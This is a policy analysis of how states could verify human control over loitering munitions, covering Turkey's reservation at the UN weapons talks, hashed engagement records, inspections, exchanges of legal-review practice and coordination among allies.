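Turkey stated how it understood the text a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that "must" in several paragraphs, including the one on legal reviews, reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Turkey would therefore conduct reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". She added that accepting the wording did not mean accepting it as customary law, and called the text a "technical reference".

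Turkey is not a party to the protocol and does not accept a customary duty to review weapons, so it may have no international obligation to review them. She does not say that Turkey fails to review its weapons.

She also said nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. No other delegation seems to have demanded source code in the open sessions that week, so the reservation looks mainly like a precaution against later demands. Turkey exports armed drones, so its industry has good commercial reasons for secrecy. An enemy could also study the code to learn what the software classifies as a tank, and build decoys to match.

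The dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya shows how much Turkey's reservation limits what other states can check. The source code could have shown whether an unsupervised attack was possible, but the manufacturer had already advertised an autonomous mode. Investigators needed the weapon's settings and records from the day of the incident to find out what happened. Turkey's statement did not mention such records, although a government could stretch "proprietary technologies" to cover them.

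### Why human control is hard to see

Satellites can photograph missile silos but not an operator's approval. A munition looks the same whether its crew has switched the approval requirement on or off. Radio signals help only a little, because a working link does not show that anybody used it, and radio silence could mean autonomy, jamming or control through a fibre-optic cable. Bode notes that most manufacturers describe their loitering munitions as having a human in or on the loop, but many also hint that the same products could attack without one.

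Mission command makes the evidence harder to collect because it spreads a decision over many people and documents. Under detailed command, an investigator might find every order in one headquarters log. At the river, the brigade's written order would give only the purpose. The battalion's mission file would hold the area and the target profile. The rules of engagement would show what the commander was allowed to attack, and the training records would show whether her staff knew about the software's trouble with tractors. She might have weighed the danger to the farmer in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

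Each document can also mislead when read alone. Strict rules of engagement prove little if the mission file allowed a search of 100 square kilometres. A long flight time may look reckless in the file but be quite careful if the flight is over a closed valley. A foreign inspector would need to read all of these documents together, and they contain much of what an army most wants to hide, including how it plans, what it knows about the enemy and where its training is weak.

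### Sealed records of attacks

On 2 September, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific institute proposed that states keep "records such as operational logs" good enough to review how a weapon had functioned. They wanted this added to a paragraph on investigations. The next day the chair cut that paragraph back to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters", so the addition probably didn't survive. Even if it had, each state would have kept its own logs and could have edited them.

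Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, had addressed that weakness in 2013. They proposed tamper-resistant records of engagements, which an international body could use to investigate a suspected violation. A modern version for a loitering munition could work like this:

1. Before launch, the control station saves the target profile, the search area, the time limit, the software version and the name of the person who authorised the attack.
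2. During the flight, the station adds every image it receives and every command the operator sends, with the time of each.
3. A computer turns the file into a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered a single character.
4. The state sends the hash to an outside body straight away and keeps the file secret.
5. If somebody later alleges an unlawful attack, the state shows the file to investigators, who compute the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the file since the state sent the first one.

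The match doesn't show that the file was true or complete to begin with. A crew could enter false details or leave an attack out. Investigators could catch some omissions if every munition carried a serial number on parts that survive the explosion. They could then ask for the file on the munition that a fragment came from, and a state that had none would have to explain why.

In the original riverside case, the commander made all her judgments before launch, so the control station would have a record of nearly all of them even if jamming later cut the link. Once the link is lost, the station receives nothing more, and the munition destroys its own memory when it hits. The record would therefore be weakest for a munition that chose a new type of target after the link failed, which is also the version that most needs an explanation.

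Governments would object that an enemy could count the hashes to learn how many attacks an army had launched. An army can avoid this by combining each day's files into one hash and sending one every day, including days without attacks. The files themselves are more sensitive. A state could show a target profile only after replacing it, or only to investigators from countries that both sides accept. Under either arrangement, a government could still refuse to open a file that proved its own crime, as governments often refuse investigators now, but it could no longer pass off an altered or invented file as the original, because the file would not match the hash.

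Approval records can show that an operator had a blurred image on the screen for 20 seconds and then pressed a button, but not whether he thought about it. Totals may reveal more than any single file, because outsiders could compare how often a unit rejected targets with how often the software was known to be wrong. An army could share these totals without disclosing any individual target, though it would probably be reluctant to.

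### Inspections

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains why the experience of nuclear inspectors does not transfer easily to AI. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept as conclusive.

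Even in nuclear arms control, proving that the other side has not rigged a measuring device is still an open problem. New START, a treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, let inspectors use neutron detectors. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) reports that inspectors confirmed that a detector responded to a calibration source but did little or no testing of its software for tampering. Proving that a drone has not been rigged is much harder, because its owner can reprogram its computer.

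Under the capability test in paragraph 25, inspectors could confirm that a munition falls within the definition far more easily than they could confirm that it falls outside. A demonstration can prove that a munition is capable of attacking alone. But watching one wait until someone approves the target would hardly ever prove that it lacks this capability, because the crew could load different software afterwards.

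Physical limits on a weapon are easier to check than rules on human judgment, though many states would prefer rules on judgment. A munition with a small battery can't search for six hours, whatever its software, and one without a suitable processor can't recognise tanks by itself. Inspectors could check a cap on flight time by timing a flight.

Secrecy is the main objection to letting outside inspectors in. Chemical weapons inspectors already deal with it through managed access, which lets the host cover sensitive equipment if it satisfies them in some other way. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recommends developing methods that confirm compliance without exposing private information. He also recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose powers states could extend quickly once they had the political will.

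Baker was writing mostly about AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips housed in large buildings. Loitering munitions are small, cheap and numerous, and a workshop can assemble them from commercial parts, so his optimism about hardware applies less well to them. Russia, which leaves the methods of control to each state, would presumably refuse to have its own inspected anyway. Baker's advice to start early still seems good.

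### Exchanging practice

Governments have made the most progress with the least intrusive option. Australia convened meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024. Experts from eight states, including the United States and Britain, attended the second, according to *Weapons* (2024), a blog post that reproduces part of the report by Renato Wolf, Lauren Sanders and colleagues. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes a third meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, where government experts explained how their countries conduct reviews.

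The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) encouraged such exchanges, within the limits of national security and proprietary information. Britain told the group in September that this was the most valuable part of the clause on reviews, because they could build confidence in the standards that states apply.

A state can explain who conducts its legal reviews and what evidence the reviewers need without revealing anything about a weapon. Other states then know that a procedure exists, but not whether the lawyers have ever used it to stop anything. The states most willing to take part in such exchanges also tend to be the ones that others worry about least.

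Governments would learn more from a common exercise. During the September session, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran workshops in which delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios. Governments could give their reviewers the same invented munition and test results, then compare the answers. If one office cleared the munition for use near towns and another limited it to open desert, each would learn about the other's standards without disclosing a real weapon.

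Conn and colleagues propose two databases. A public one would list autonomous capabilities with their uses, programming techniques and known risks. For each weapon, the developer would keep a longer, mostly secret record of its components, how they interact, what could go wrong at each stage from design to deployment, and which people are responsible. They take the model from aviation, where investigators look for the cause of a crash across the aircraft's whole life. Their example includes, under facial recognition, the question of whether the software can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering.

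The secret record would greatly help a state's own reviewers. Other governments would see only the public list. They could learn from it that facial recognition is risky, but not who has put it in a drone. Reaching Critical Will lists a 2025 working paper in which Brazil suggested a technical standard for ethical robotics as a building block for confidence-building measures. Shared terms are useful, but for the states in Geneva, agreeing on a term has not settled their disagreements about weapons.

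The Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency in Europe, offers a more demanding precedent. It required the first state to deploy a new type of major weapon in Europe to demonstrate it to the others within a year. A similar demonstration could show foreign officers what a munition's operator sees and how long he has to respond. They would learn whether the screen was good enough for anyone to exercise judgment, though not how the army uses the munition in war. Cooperation under the Vienna Document largely broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine, so this kind of measure works best between states that are not already enemies.

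### What allies have to settle

Allies can ask each other questions that they would never answer for an enemy, and they have stronger reasons to ask. There seems to be no well-documented case of two allies reconciling different definitions of autonomy before an operation, though a documented case shows what can go wrong when allies share a battlefield with an automated weapon.

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen. Bode's analysis of air defence draws on this and other friendly-fire incidents. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all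 over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed and some of its own communications equipment.

A human approved the shot, so a shared definition of autonomy would not have saved that aircraft. The British needed to know how the American software recognised a missile, which codes the battery had loaded and what its crew would do without a link to headquarters. An ally could disclose these practical details without handing over source code.

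Definitions matter more when one ally sells or lends a weapon to another. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* warned before the 2024 Sydney meeting that Britain and Australia differed from the United States on several principles for military AI and on who is responsible for a system, and that this ambiguity made coordination harder. Conn and colleagues want developers to record whether a country may lawfully deploy a system that another country designed. An Australian lawyer can't just adopt the Pentagon's answer, because Australia has joined treaties that the United States has not, and the Pentagon may have approved the weapon for use in deserts when Australia wants to use it on islands.

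Before they share such a munition, the two armies would have to agree on at least these points:

- what test data the seller hands over, and whether the buyer may run its own trials;
- who may change the target profile, and whether the seller must announce updates in time for a new review;
- what the munition does when it loses its link, since a buyer may want it to disarm where the seller wants it to continue;
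- who keeps the records of an attack, and whether both can read them after an accident.

Shared data needs the same care. Britain's agreement to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data gives its engineers images that no test range could supply, along with the labels attached to them. If Ukrainian analysts marked every lorry near the front as military, British software could learn to do the same in places where most lorries are civilian, and British reviewers would have to discover this before clearing the software. Transfers to third countries raise another problem, which Armenia wanted the Geneva text to address, but the revised draft of 3 September left such transfers out.

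The ban on cluster munitions is a useful precedent for joint operations. It lets members fight beside states that still use those weapons, but members may not use them or expressly ask for them when the choice of munition is theirs alone. No equivalent rule exists for autonomous weapons. For example, a French battalion could ask an American brigade to stop the enemy from crossing a river, and the brigade could send a munition that may choose new types of target for itself. The French ethics committee would have forbidden France to use that munition, but the French officer asked only for the crossing to be stopped and did not request a particular weapon.

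Mission command encourages that kind of request, because officers learn to ask for an effect and leave the method to whoever provides it. This saves time among units with the same rules, but when allies' rules differ, an officer can get a partner to use a weapon her own government has renounced, perhaps without knowing it. France could avoid this by adding one line to its requests for fire support, naming the weapons it will not accept. The Americans would then have to tell the French which munitions can change their own targets, and the French would have to decide what to do if only those munitions were in range.
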